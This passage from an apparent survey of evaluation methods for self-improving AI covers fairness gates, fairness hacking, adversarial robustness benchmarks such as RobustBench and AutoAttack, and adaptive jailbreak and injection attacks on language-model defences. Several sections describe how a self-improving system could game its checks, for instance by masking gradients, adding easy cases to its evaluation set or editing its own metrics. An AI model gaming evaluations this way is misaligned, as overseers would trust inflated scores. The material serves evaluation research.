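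The t-test assumes that $\bar Z$ is roughly normally distributed. A stricter version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors within a known range but needs far more data. In an artificial example about job applicants, the stricter version needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000. Both kept the share of unfair models below 5%.

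The guarantee covers one candidate. If a developer gets no model, changes some settings and tries again on the same test data, an unfair model has another chance to pass with each attempt. A candidate exactly at the limit passes about 2.5% of the time, because the test splits the permitted 5% chance of error between the two directions of unfairness. If 20 such candidates were tested and their results were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time.

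The procedure also needs an acceptable fallback for when no new model passes. Thomas and colleagues recommend the procedure mainly where an existing system can stay in use. A self-improving system can keep its current version, but this protects people only if that version is fair enough.

### Five definitions and two rival methods

In the first experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained each model 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time, and their method always returned a model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because any two of the training sets differed by only one student.

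A second experiment provides a better test. The models predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and Thomas and colleagues drew 250 random training samples of each size. They checked the resulting models on a larger set of other students and repeated the experiment with five definitions of fairness:

| Definition | Comparison between men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Lower selection rate divided by the higher one | At least 0.80 |
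| Demographic parity | Difference in selection rates | 15 points |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in the share of strong students rejected | 20 points |
| Predictive equality | Difference in the share of weak students accepted | 20 points |
| Equalised odds | Sum of the previous two differences | 35 points |

The Seldonian methods broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and sample size. Ordinary classifiers, which did not account for fairness, usually broke it. Two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke it under some definitions. With small samples, they often did so even for the definitions they were built to enforce. The Seldonian methods gave up accuracy on small samples to achieve their reliability, and they often returned no model.

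The comparison was not entirely even, because one of the settings for Fairlearn was a tolerance of 1.0, which allows any difference in rates. But Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* later repeated the comparison with a newer version of Fairlearn and found the same pattern. The newer version reached nearly the best accuracy with almost any amount of data, but it was still very likely to violate the disparate-impact limit at most sample sizes. The Seldonian method needed the most data and was the only one that always met the limits. The rerun is not independent, since it comes from the university where the Seldonian method originated.

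The final test explains most of this difference, and it does not depend on how the candidate was made. Seldonian ML notes that any algorithm may choose the candidate if it does not use the test data. Fairlearn or a self-improving agent could therefore supply candidates for the same test.

Thomas and colleagues also compared a gate with a penalty in a simulation of insulin treatment. A standard learning method whose objective penalized low blood sugar still often proposed dosing rules that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials, and found better rules after one to five months of simulated data.

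### Equal by sex and by race, unequal in combination

A gate enforces only what it measures, and the grade test measures average error by group. A model that overrates half of the women by 0.5 grade points and underrates the other half by 0.5 has an average error of zero for women. If its errors for men also average zero, it passes the test perfectly.

Methods that improve a fairness score can have similar side effects. *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* used school test results from Texas to test methods that alter the training data or adjust the predictions. Fairness improved by 22% on average, but the resulting models overgeneralised about groups. *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* (2026) points out that altered data may also misrepresent individual students.

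Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a simple example of unfairness that a suite can miss. Suppose that a population contains equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and that a model selects all black men and all white women and nobody else:

| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
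| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The gap is zero both by sex and by race, even though black women and white men have no chance of selection. If half of the people in each combination of sex and race deserve selection, error rates are also equal between the sexes and between the races.

This can happen without developers intending it. An optimiser that selects for accuracy, with separate fairness checks for sex and race, will keep a candidate that passes both checks but gains accuracy at the expense of one combination of sex and race. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods often satisfy limits on single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations.

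The obvious repair is to check every combination, but ten yes-or-no attributes already define 1,024 groups, and some of them may contain almost nobody. Kearns and colleagues therefore weight each group's gap by its size. For selection rates, they require

$$P(g)\,\bigl|P(f(X)=1)-P(f(X)=1\mid g)\bigr|\le\gamma$$

for every group $g$, where $P(g)$ is the group's share of the population. In the example, each combined group makes up a quarter of the population and differs from the overall selection rate by 50 points. The weighted gap is 0.125, which fails a limit of 0.01. But if the overall selection rate is 50% and a model never selects a group that makes up 1% of the population, the weighted gap is only 0.005, and the model passes. Weighting makes the estimates reliable at the cost of protecting small minorities less.

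Finding the worst-treated group is also hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, it is as difficult as a learning problem with no known efficient solution. Ordinary learning methods often work well enough in practice, so their algorithm uses them to alternate between proposing a classifier and looking for the group that the classifier treats worst. On a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, the algorithm produced useful classifiers with similar false-positive rates across a very large class of groups. As with BenchJack's search for exploits, failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

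No suite can protect every conceivable group, so somebody has to choose which ones to protect. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

### Choosing the test after seeing the results

That choice lets a developer make a model look fair. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to do this. A developer can test many groupings and report the convenient ones, or test many metrics and report the best.

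For the first, they simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time for everyone. Some attributes still showed large differences by chance. At the 5% level, roughly 50 of the 1,000 would show a significant difference even though the algorithm had no bias.

They then trained a model to predict how much health care people would use, based on an American medical survey, and examined 134 attributes. The table shows the differences by race under three metrics, with ordinary 95% confidence intervals and with intervals that have a Bonferroni correction for 134 comparisons:

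| Metric | Difference (points) | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

Meding and Hagendorff recommend such corrections because they prevent false alarms. But a developer can also use a correction to hide a real gap. Adding 133 other attributes to the analysis makes two of the three racial differences statistically insignificant. This trick fails against a Seldonian gate because a wider interval makes a model less likely to pass.

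Choosing the metric is harder to prevent. For race, 4 of 12 metrics pointed to bias against white people and 8 to bias against black people. More data or stricter statistics would not necessarily settle the disagreement, because the metrics measure different things and all the differences may be real. Meding and Hagendorff advise analysts to choose and justify the groups and the metric before seeing any results, and to ignore differences too small to matter.

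*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not say how to measure it. The paper also shows that reducing several possible outcomes to two can distort the result. For example, a bank might offer loans on good terms, offer them on bad terms or refuse them. If it accepts 80% of applicants from each of two groups but gives good terms to 40% of one group and 10% of the other, a metric that counts only acceptances will show no gap.

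A self-improving system that can edit its own evaluation could make the same convenient choices through search, without intent to deceive. The developer should therefore set the metric, the groups and the limits before the run and store them where the system cannot change them.

### Why equal precision can mean unequal errors

Even an honest developer has to choose between metrics. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag applicants who are likely to default on a loan. In group A, 50% of applicants would default, and in group B, 30% would. In both groups, 80% of the people the model flags would default (its precision), and the model misses 20% of defaulters.

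| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 60 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

The false-positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model wrongly flags. Reliable borrowers in group A face more than twice the risk of this error, although a flag is equally trustworthy in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the general formula:

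$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Here $p$ is the group's base rate (the share who would default), PPV is the precision and FNR is the miss rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false-positive rates must differ unless the precision is perfect. This follows from the arithmetic, so better training or more data cannot remove the conflict while the model still produces false positives.

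The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. These claims can both be true because the groups reoffend at different rates. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal across the groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones.

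Developers can equalise the false-positive rates by using different thresholds, but this leaves some people worse off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the threshold for the second group raises its rate to 26.9%, which closes the gap without helping anyone in the first group. For every 1,000 people in the second group, the lower threshold wrongly flags 123 more and correctly flags 78 more. Precision for that group falls from 68.5% to about 54%.

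Whether the change is good depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to detention, 123 more people are detained unjustly. If it leads to a scholarship, 78 more deserving students receive one, and the 123 errors cost the sponsor money. A suite therefore has to specify whose harm it limits, which a single "fairness" figure would hide. For a loan, a gate on false-positive rates protects reliable borrowers from refusal, a gate on miss rates concerns bad loans that the bank fails to detect, and a gate on precision ensures that a flag is equally likely to be correct for each group.

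Even a suitable metric can improve without helping the people it is meant to protect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that a group's false-positive rate falls if its data include more low-risk people. Suppose a court wrongly detains 100 of 500 defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 20%. If the police arrest another 500 people who would not reoffend and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 10%, but the same 100 people are still detained. A system that can add easy cases to its own evaluation set could exploit the metric in the same way.

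The conflict is less severe when small differences are acceptable. The two false-positive rates in the loan example differ by 11.4 points, which would pass the 20-point limit that Thomas and colleagues used when predicting student grades. With a limit of 5 points, no model with that precision and miss rate could pass. A Seldonian procedure that also required equal precision and equal miss rates might then never return a model. UMass' *AI Safety*, which explains the method for a general audience, gives incompatible definitions of fairness as one reason for allowing the procedure to return no model.

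Real student data show a similar conflict. A study reported in AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* tested several methods of reducing bias on the records of 15,244 American students. None removed the disparities under every definition of fairness.

### Searching for accuracy and fairness together

A developer can use a chosen metric while searching for a model as well as when evaluating the final one. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) did this for a model that detects fraud in applications for bank accounts. The data contained more than 500,000 applications over six months, about 1% of them fraudulent. The search covered five types of model and their settings. The selected model had to catch as much fraud as possible while wrongly refusing fewer than 5% of legitimate applicants.

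Cruz and colleagues defined fairness as the lowest false-positive rate of any age group divided by the highest, so that 100% means equal treatment. This metric limits harm to honest people who would lose access to an account. They modified three standard search methods to maximise

$$g=\alpha\cdot\text{fraud caught}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{fairness}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5, except in one version of Hyperband. Hyperband tries many settings on a small part of the training data and gives more data to the most promising ones. In the special version, the search adjusted the weight as it went, giving more weight to fairness when the models so far were more accurate than fair. The table shows averages over 15 runs on held-out data:

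| Search method | Fraud caught | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband, accuracy only | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| Hyperband, equal weights | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Hyperband, adjusted weights | 64.0% | 74.2% |
| Random search, accuracy only | 68.1% | 45.0% |
| Random search, equal weights | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| TPE, accuracy only | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| TPE, equal weights | 59.2% | 80.0% |

With ordinary Hyperband, legitimate applicants in the worst-treated age group were nearly three times as likely to be refused as those in the best-treated one. Adjusted weights reduced this ratio to about 1.3, and the bank would approve 411 more legitimate older applicants per month, but about 44 more of every 1,000 fraudulent applications would get through.

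Fairness improved with relatively little loss of accuracy because models that caught similar amounts of fraud differed widely in fairness. A search based only on accuracy does not favour the fairer ones. When Cruz and colleagues added a specialised method for training fair classifiers to the search, it contributed only one of the best trade-offs, and the search never selected it. The loss of accuracy may be larger elsewhere. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fairness constraints reduce accuracy more when group membership adds a lot of predictive information.

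Adding the two scores allows a familiar exploit. A program that refuses 5% of applicants at random catches 5% of fraud and scores 100% on fairness. With equal weights, its combined score is 52.5, slightly more than the 51.8 of the model from ordinary Hyperband. Cruz and colleagues' searches found much better models than either, but a search with fewer good options might not. It would be safer to choose the model that catches the most fraud among those that meet a minimum fairness score.

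Such a gate would still need a margin for error. In Cruz and colleagues' results, selection does not appear to have inflated the fairness scores, which were 3 to 6 points higher on the held-out data for all seven methods. But the score for Hyperband with adjusted weights rose from 68.1% on the data used for selection to 74.2% on the held-out data. A gate at 70%, applied to these averages without a confidence interval, would have failed the method on the selection data and passed it on the held-out data.

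### How many people a fairness gate needs

The amount of data required follows from the Seldonian rule. Suppose that a model has an error rate of about 20% in two groups, that the true gap is 2 points and that the gate allows 5. With $n$ people in each group, the standard error of the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{n}+\frac{0.2\times0.8}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.32}{n}}.$$

To pass at 95% confidence, the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors has to be below 5 points. The measured gap will be above 2 points about half the time and below it half the time. For an even chance of passing, 1.645 standard errors can therefore be at most 3 points:

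$$n=0.32\left(\frac{1.645}{0.03}\right)^2\approx 960.$$

With 960 people per group, an acceptable model would still fail about half the time. An 80% chance of passing requires about 2,200 per group. If the true gap is 4 points instead of 2, even a 50% chance requires about 8,700, because the margin shrinks from 3 points to 1. Thomas and colleagues' version divides the permitted error between the two directions of unfairness, which raises the 960 to about 1,370. Using Hoeffding's inequality would raise the 960 to about 6,700 even without that division.

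These figures count only the people used to compute the metric. A gate on miss rates for loan defaults needs 960 defaulters in each group, which means 3,200 applicants per group if 30% of applicants default. Bank fraud has a base rate of 1%, so the same gate would need 96,000 people per group.

Checking more subgroups requires more people for two reasons. First, each subgroup needs its own sample, so a suite needs 96,000 people to include 960 from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Second, a good model has to pass every comparison. Suppose a suite compares women with men in ten age bands, and the true gap in each band is 2 points. If the model has a 50% chance of passing in each band, it will pass all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. To have a 50% chance of passing all ten, it needs a 93% chance in each band, which takes about 3,500 people per group. The confidence level for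 each comparison can stay at 95%, because a model that is unfair in one band still has to pass the test for that band.

Repeated rounds create a different problem, since every unfair candidate could pass by luck. For 1,600 candidates, as in the earlier example of 200 rounds, the Bonferroni correction makes the gate use 4.0 standard errors instead of 1.645. The following table gives the sample needed for an even chance of accepting a good model:

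| Comparisons | Candidates | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 960 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 1 | 3,500 | 70,000 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 5,700 | 11,400 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 10,800 | 215,000 |

The last two rows assume that the system does not use earlier test results to design later candidates. If it does, the developer needs a stricter error budget, such as the one in REUSE.

A gate on how much each change widens the gap would need a smaller sample, because the developer can test the old and new versions on the same people. If exactly one of the two versions is wrong about 4% of people, the variance falls to a quarter, and so does the sample required for a given margin. But small losses can add up. Twenty changes that each widen the gap by a quarter of a point would all pass a gate that allows half a point per change, and together they would widen it by 5 points. The developer would still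 need to test the total gap occasionally on fresh data.

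## RobustBench: scoring robustness by the strongest known attack

A fairness gate compares averages, so it can rely on a random sample of people. Robustness against an attacker depends on the worst case, which random sampling reveals little about. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. If an attacker may change every value by up to 8, one image can have up to $17^{3072}$ altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. The attack succeeds if any one of these versions fools the classifier, so an evaluator has to search for one that does.

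Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard for image classifiers around such searches.

### Why a weak attack gives a high score

Robust accuracy, $R$, is another name for accuracy under attack: the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Evaluators estimate it with a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, where each attack $a$ turns the image $x_i$ into a permitted altered version $a(x_i)$:

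$$\hat R_{\mathcal{A}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbf{1}\left[f(a(x_i))=y_i\right].$$

The attacks try only some of the permitted changes, so $\hat R_{\mathcal{A}}$ can't be lower than the robust accuracy $R$ on the same images. Adding an attack to $\mathcal{A}$ adds one more term to each minimum, which can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the reverse, so the estimate falls or stays the same.

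Robust accuracy should count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Suppose two attacks each leave a classifier with 60% accuracy. If they fool it on entirely different images, it withstands both attacks on only 20% of the images, but an evaluator who reports accuracy under the single strongest attack will still publish 60%.

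Unlike sampling error, the error from a weak attack always raises the score and does not shrink with more test images. A system that selects on this score will therefore favour classifiers whose adversarial examples are hard to find, whether or not the classifiers are robust.

Mathematical proofs give a lower limit on robust accuracy, because they count only the images for which they show that no permitted change causes an error. This limit is usually well below the true figure, but occasionally it comes close to the upper limit set by attacks. For one classifier of handwritten digits, a proof guaranteed 93.32% accuracy and the best attacks reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so its robust accuracy lies between those figures.

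### Thirteen defences against image attacks

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to increase the classifier's error $L$. A standard attack repeats the step

$$x_{k+1}=\text{Proj}\left(x_k+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_k,y)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj moves the image back within the permitted limit. A defence can stop this attack by making the gradient useless, even if many altered images still fool the classifier.

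An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with a test against such an attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them, at least in part. The table shows robust accuracy for three of them, two of which had two versions. Adversarial training, which appears in two rows, means training a classifier on attacked images.

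| Defence | Earlier attack | Tramèr and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical training, integrated classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical training, generative classifier | 55% | 37% |

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals survive, so the error jumps up and down and the gradient at one point doesn't reliably predict the error at nearby points. Averaging over 20,000 nearby points gave the attack a usable direction. Another defence passed its outputs through an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out. Rounding errors in these two operations made the gradient unstable, and removing the operations broke the defence.

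A self-improving system that mutates code at random could insert the same two operations as in the second case. The classifier would give the same answers as before, but its measured robustness would rise, so the system would keep the change.

Some of the defences retained some robustness, but ME-Net with adversarial training scored below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone. The earlier evaluators had not been careless. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of asymmetrical training had done everything right, and initially expected the defence to hold. The flaw was in the attack's objective, which wasted part of the permitted change on raising the scores of detectors that the attacker didn't need to fool.

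They conclude that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Selecting systems by their performance against a fixed list of attacks is therefore unsafe.

### AutoAttack

A fixed list can still be a useful minimum. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced, combines four attacks that need no tuning for each defence:

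1. APGD-CE follows the gradient of the usual training error and adjusts its own step size.
2. APGD-DLR does the same with a different measure of error.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and uses only the classifier's outputs, not its gradient.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones.

The second measure of error deals with a simple way to hide the gradient. Suppose a classifier gives its three most likely classes scores of 10, 8 and 2. It assigns the first class a probability of about 88%, and the usual error has a clear gradient. If the developer multiplies all scores by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the probability rounds to exactly 100% and the gradient to zero. APGD-DLR is based on a ratio of differences between scores,

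$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. It equals $-0.25$ before and after the multiplication. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time.)

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had claimed for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the one from its developers' own test, which took much more computation. The table, which covers five CIFAR-10 classifiers, shows why four attacks are better than one. Its last column counts an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

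| Defence | Claimed | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
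| Alternative training loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The errors also changed the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested with the standard limit of 8, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training had the highest and second-highest claimed accuracy. Under AutoAttack they ranked 17th and 22nd, and the model in third place moved up to first. Hidden gradients inflate the scores of only the models that have them, whereas the harder ImageNet test images affected all models alike and so left their order almost intact.

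### Admission rules and outside attacks

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test and excludes three kinds of classifier that tend to defeat it:

- classifiers whose gradient is zero, for example because they round their inputs
- classifiers that make random choices, so the same image can get different answers
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for every input, which makes the gradient very expensive to compute

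Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make the search harder without making the classifier much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules could discourage useful research, such as work on randomness, which can improve robustness and make some guarantees possible. They exempt defences with concrete proofs from their criticism.

A new entry on the RobustBench leaderboard needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained model so that the organisers can test it. Anyone may then submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard has one column for a model's accuracy under AutoAttack and another for its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

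AutoAttack also issues a warning that it may have failed if Square Attack, which ignores gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. In that case, the gradients are probably misleading. The k-winners-take-all model triggered this warning. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 52.4% to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack had reduced the accuracy of the same kind of defence to almost zero.

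The warning can miss smaller errors. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an added step for finished classifiers that suppresses small variations in their internal signals. As of April 2026, RobustBench listed the best CIFAR-10 classifier at 73.71%, and the same classifier with this step at 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the step reduced the modified classifier's accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, the step appeared to raise accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but RobustBench gives the modified classifier's best known accuracy as 42.25%. Neither entry carried a warning. A self-improving system that selected changes by AutoAttack accuracy alone would have accepted the step both times, for apparent gains of 1.6 and 2.1 points, although the adapted attacks suggest that it slightly reduced accuracy.

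### Changes outside the permitted set

A high rank on RobustBench reflects robustness only to the changes that the particular leaderboard permits. The main leaderboards limit either the change to each colour value or the total size of the change. They do not cover rotated objects, stickers or colour shifts across the whole image. A separate leaderboard covers common image corruptions, but it averages results across them and involves no attacker.

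*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the leading CIFAR-10 models against several types of size limit at once and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. Developers had trained most of these models against only one type, so some drop is unsurprising, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within that limit. Croce and colleagues themselves caution that good results on RobustBench do not guarantee safety in use.

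The score also omits properties that robust training can damage. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence was off by about 4 points on average, compared with 21 for the robust classifiers, most of which were underconfident. Simple rescaling removed much of this error. Robustness also varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer. Models with higher robust accuracy generally had smaller differences between classes, although one training method noticeably widened them.

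Robust models also usually lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs. RobustBench lists no ordinary classifiers for comparison, so *VanillaBench* (2026) added them. It found that recent robust models have come closer to the accuracy of ordinary classifiers but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets.

A very strong attack has a different drawback when a developer starts from an ordinary classifier. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all classifiers without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. Such scores barely distinguish the classifiers, so they would give an optimiser no useful feedback. The study used a weaker attack, which can rank these models but estimates their robustness less reliably.

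### Examples that people write

Attacks on text are harder to automate because a small edit can change the right answer. *Dynabench* (2021), the platform for which Dynaboard scores models, asks people to write examples that fool a model as it answers them live. After a round, developers can train a stronger model on the new examples and ask people to attack it again. Fooling the model gets harder as models improve. In the later rounds of one such dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, paid workers succeeded in fewer than one in ten attempts.

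*Dynatask* (2022) lists two studies from 2021 with mixed results on whether this training helps elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues found that question-answering models trained on such examples usually did better on other adversarial questions but worse on ordinary questions from other sources. Wallace and colleagues collected examples over many rounds, and models trained on them made fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary examples. More rounds may give more varied examples, but the studies also used different tasks, so they do not settle the question.

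*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU* (2023) raises another problem with using these examples as a test: they depend on the model that people were trying to fool, overemphasise rare events and may concentrate on a few of that model's weaknesses. In an extreme case, a test contains only examples that the current version of a system got wrong, so that version scores 0%. A new version that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will score above zero, and a self-improving system will accept it. The developer could avoid this by having people attack both versions equally, or by adding ordinary examples and requiring that accuracy on them doesn't fall.

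### New hospitals and regions

A model can also fail when nobody is attacking it. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets in which the test data come from a different setting than the training data. One task is to detect tumours in tissue from a hospital that supplied no training images. Others use satellite images from later years or reviews by new users. Several tasks measure performance on the region or group where the model does worst, instead of its average performance.

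Measuring the harm from a change of setting requires separating unfamiliarity from difficulty. Suppose a model scores 90% at its training hospitals and 75% at a new one. The new hospital's images may simply be harder, as the new ImageNet images seem to have been. A developer can check by training a second model partly on other images from the new hospital and testing it on the same tissue. If the second model scores 88%, unfamiliarity explains 13 of the 15 points lost, but if it scores 77%, unfamiliarity explains only two. WILDS makes similar comparisons, adapted to each dataset because the data do not always allow the ideal one.

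The collection does not show how large such losses usually are, because its creators chose datasets on which standard models did much worse in the new setting and left out others where they found no large drop.

WILDS has no attacker, so scores from 2021 and 2026 come from the same test. But an optimiser can overfit the fixed data, and the suite reveals only failures that occur in its chosen settings.

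### Defences for language models

Developers of language models have repeated the mistakes made in early tests of image defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) re-tested 12 defences against prompts that try to make a model break its rules or follow a stranger's commands. In most of the original tests, almost no attacks had succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defences. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario, including those where a fixed set of attacks had failed completely.

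*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) responds to such results by reporting only numbers from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence. The study lacked the resources for an adaptive attack on one defence, and it says so instead of giving that defence an easier test. It also notes that its attacks are harder than those in the original evaluations, so lower scores do not mean that the original measurements were wrong.

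The results of even an adaptive test may not hold for the next version of a model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that the measured attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on a later point release. The success rate of one low-effort type of attack rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on the point release.

Much of Fable 5's apparent advantage under adaptive attack came from declining to engage. Refusing would not raise an image classifier's robust accuracy, which counts only correct answers. A language model that refused every request would have a perfect record against attacks but be useless, like the model in Dynaboard that always gives the same answer. A suite that measures attack success should therefore also require the model to complete harmless tasks.

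### Comparing scores over time

An attacker can find failures that a suite's designers did not foresee, but the score then depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. If a model scores 60% under last year's attacks and its successor scores 58% under this year's, the successor may still be more robust. RobustBench can resolve such cases by running the new attack on the old model, because it keeps copies of many of the models. Its AutoAttack column gives comparable scores. Its best known accuracy column is closer to a model's true robustness but depends on how much attention the model has received, so a model that nobody has tried to break may keep an inflated score for years.

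Running the attacks also takes a lot of computing time. On one graphics processor, AutoAttack took 11.8 hours to test a mid-sized CIFAR-10 model. At that rate, the 1,600 candidates in the earlier example of a 200-round run would take more than two years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saved time by using a quarter of the test images, fewer steps and no FAB, which made scores about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard. That error is small when every model gets the same reduced test. But it may grow if a system selects on the reduced test for hundreds of rounds, because the system will keep changes that defeat only the reduced attacks. A developer could use the reduced test to discard weak candidates and run the full one before accepting a change.

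An adapted attack is harder to include in such a loop. An attack designed for the current version may fail against a new one only because the code has changed, which would make the new version look more robust. Both versions need attacks adapted to them with similar effort. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could do this comprehensively. Coding agents might now do part of the work, as BenchJack does when it searches a patched benchmark for new exploits, but a failed search would still give only an upper limit on robustness.

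## AI4AI-Bench and SelfImprove-Bench: testing whether improvements carry over

Developers of self-improving systems need to know whether an improvement still helps outside the tasks that produced it. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this. In AI4AI-Bench, an agent rewrites a training algorithm, and a grader it cannot access measures the result. SelfImprove-Bench tests agents on newly generated games, including some that are harder than the games they learned from and some of a different kind.

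### Four hours to improve a training algorithm

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, collected ten research projects whose code trains or modifies an AI model. Each attempt has four steps:

1. The agent receives the code, a starting model and a cheap proxy metric, which it may compute as often as it likes.
2. It has four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm. It then submits source code, without any trained weights or stored data.
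3. The benchmark runs the submitted code from scratch for up to 12 hours.
4. A fixed grader outside the agent's environment scores up to three saved versions of the resulting model and counts the best.

The original code goes through the same procedure. Chi and colleagues tested 29 configurations of language model, coding tool and reasoning effort, each of which attempted every task once:

| Task | What the code does | Final metric | Original code | Best of 29 |
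|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1 | Fine-tunes a coding model | Pass rate on 175 programming problems | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| RAGEN | Trains a model on Sokoban puzzles by reinforcement learning | Share of 512 other puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% |
| OPD | Trains a small model to imitate a teacher model | Accuracy on 60 competition maths questions | 43.6% | 44.9% |
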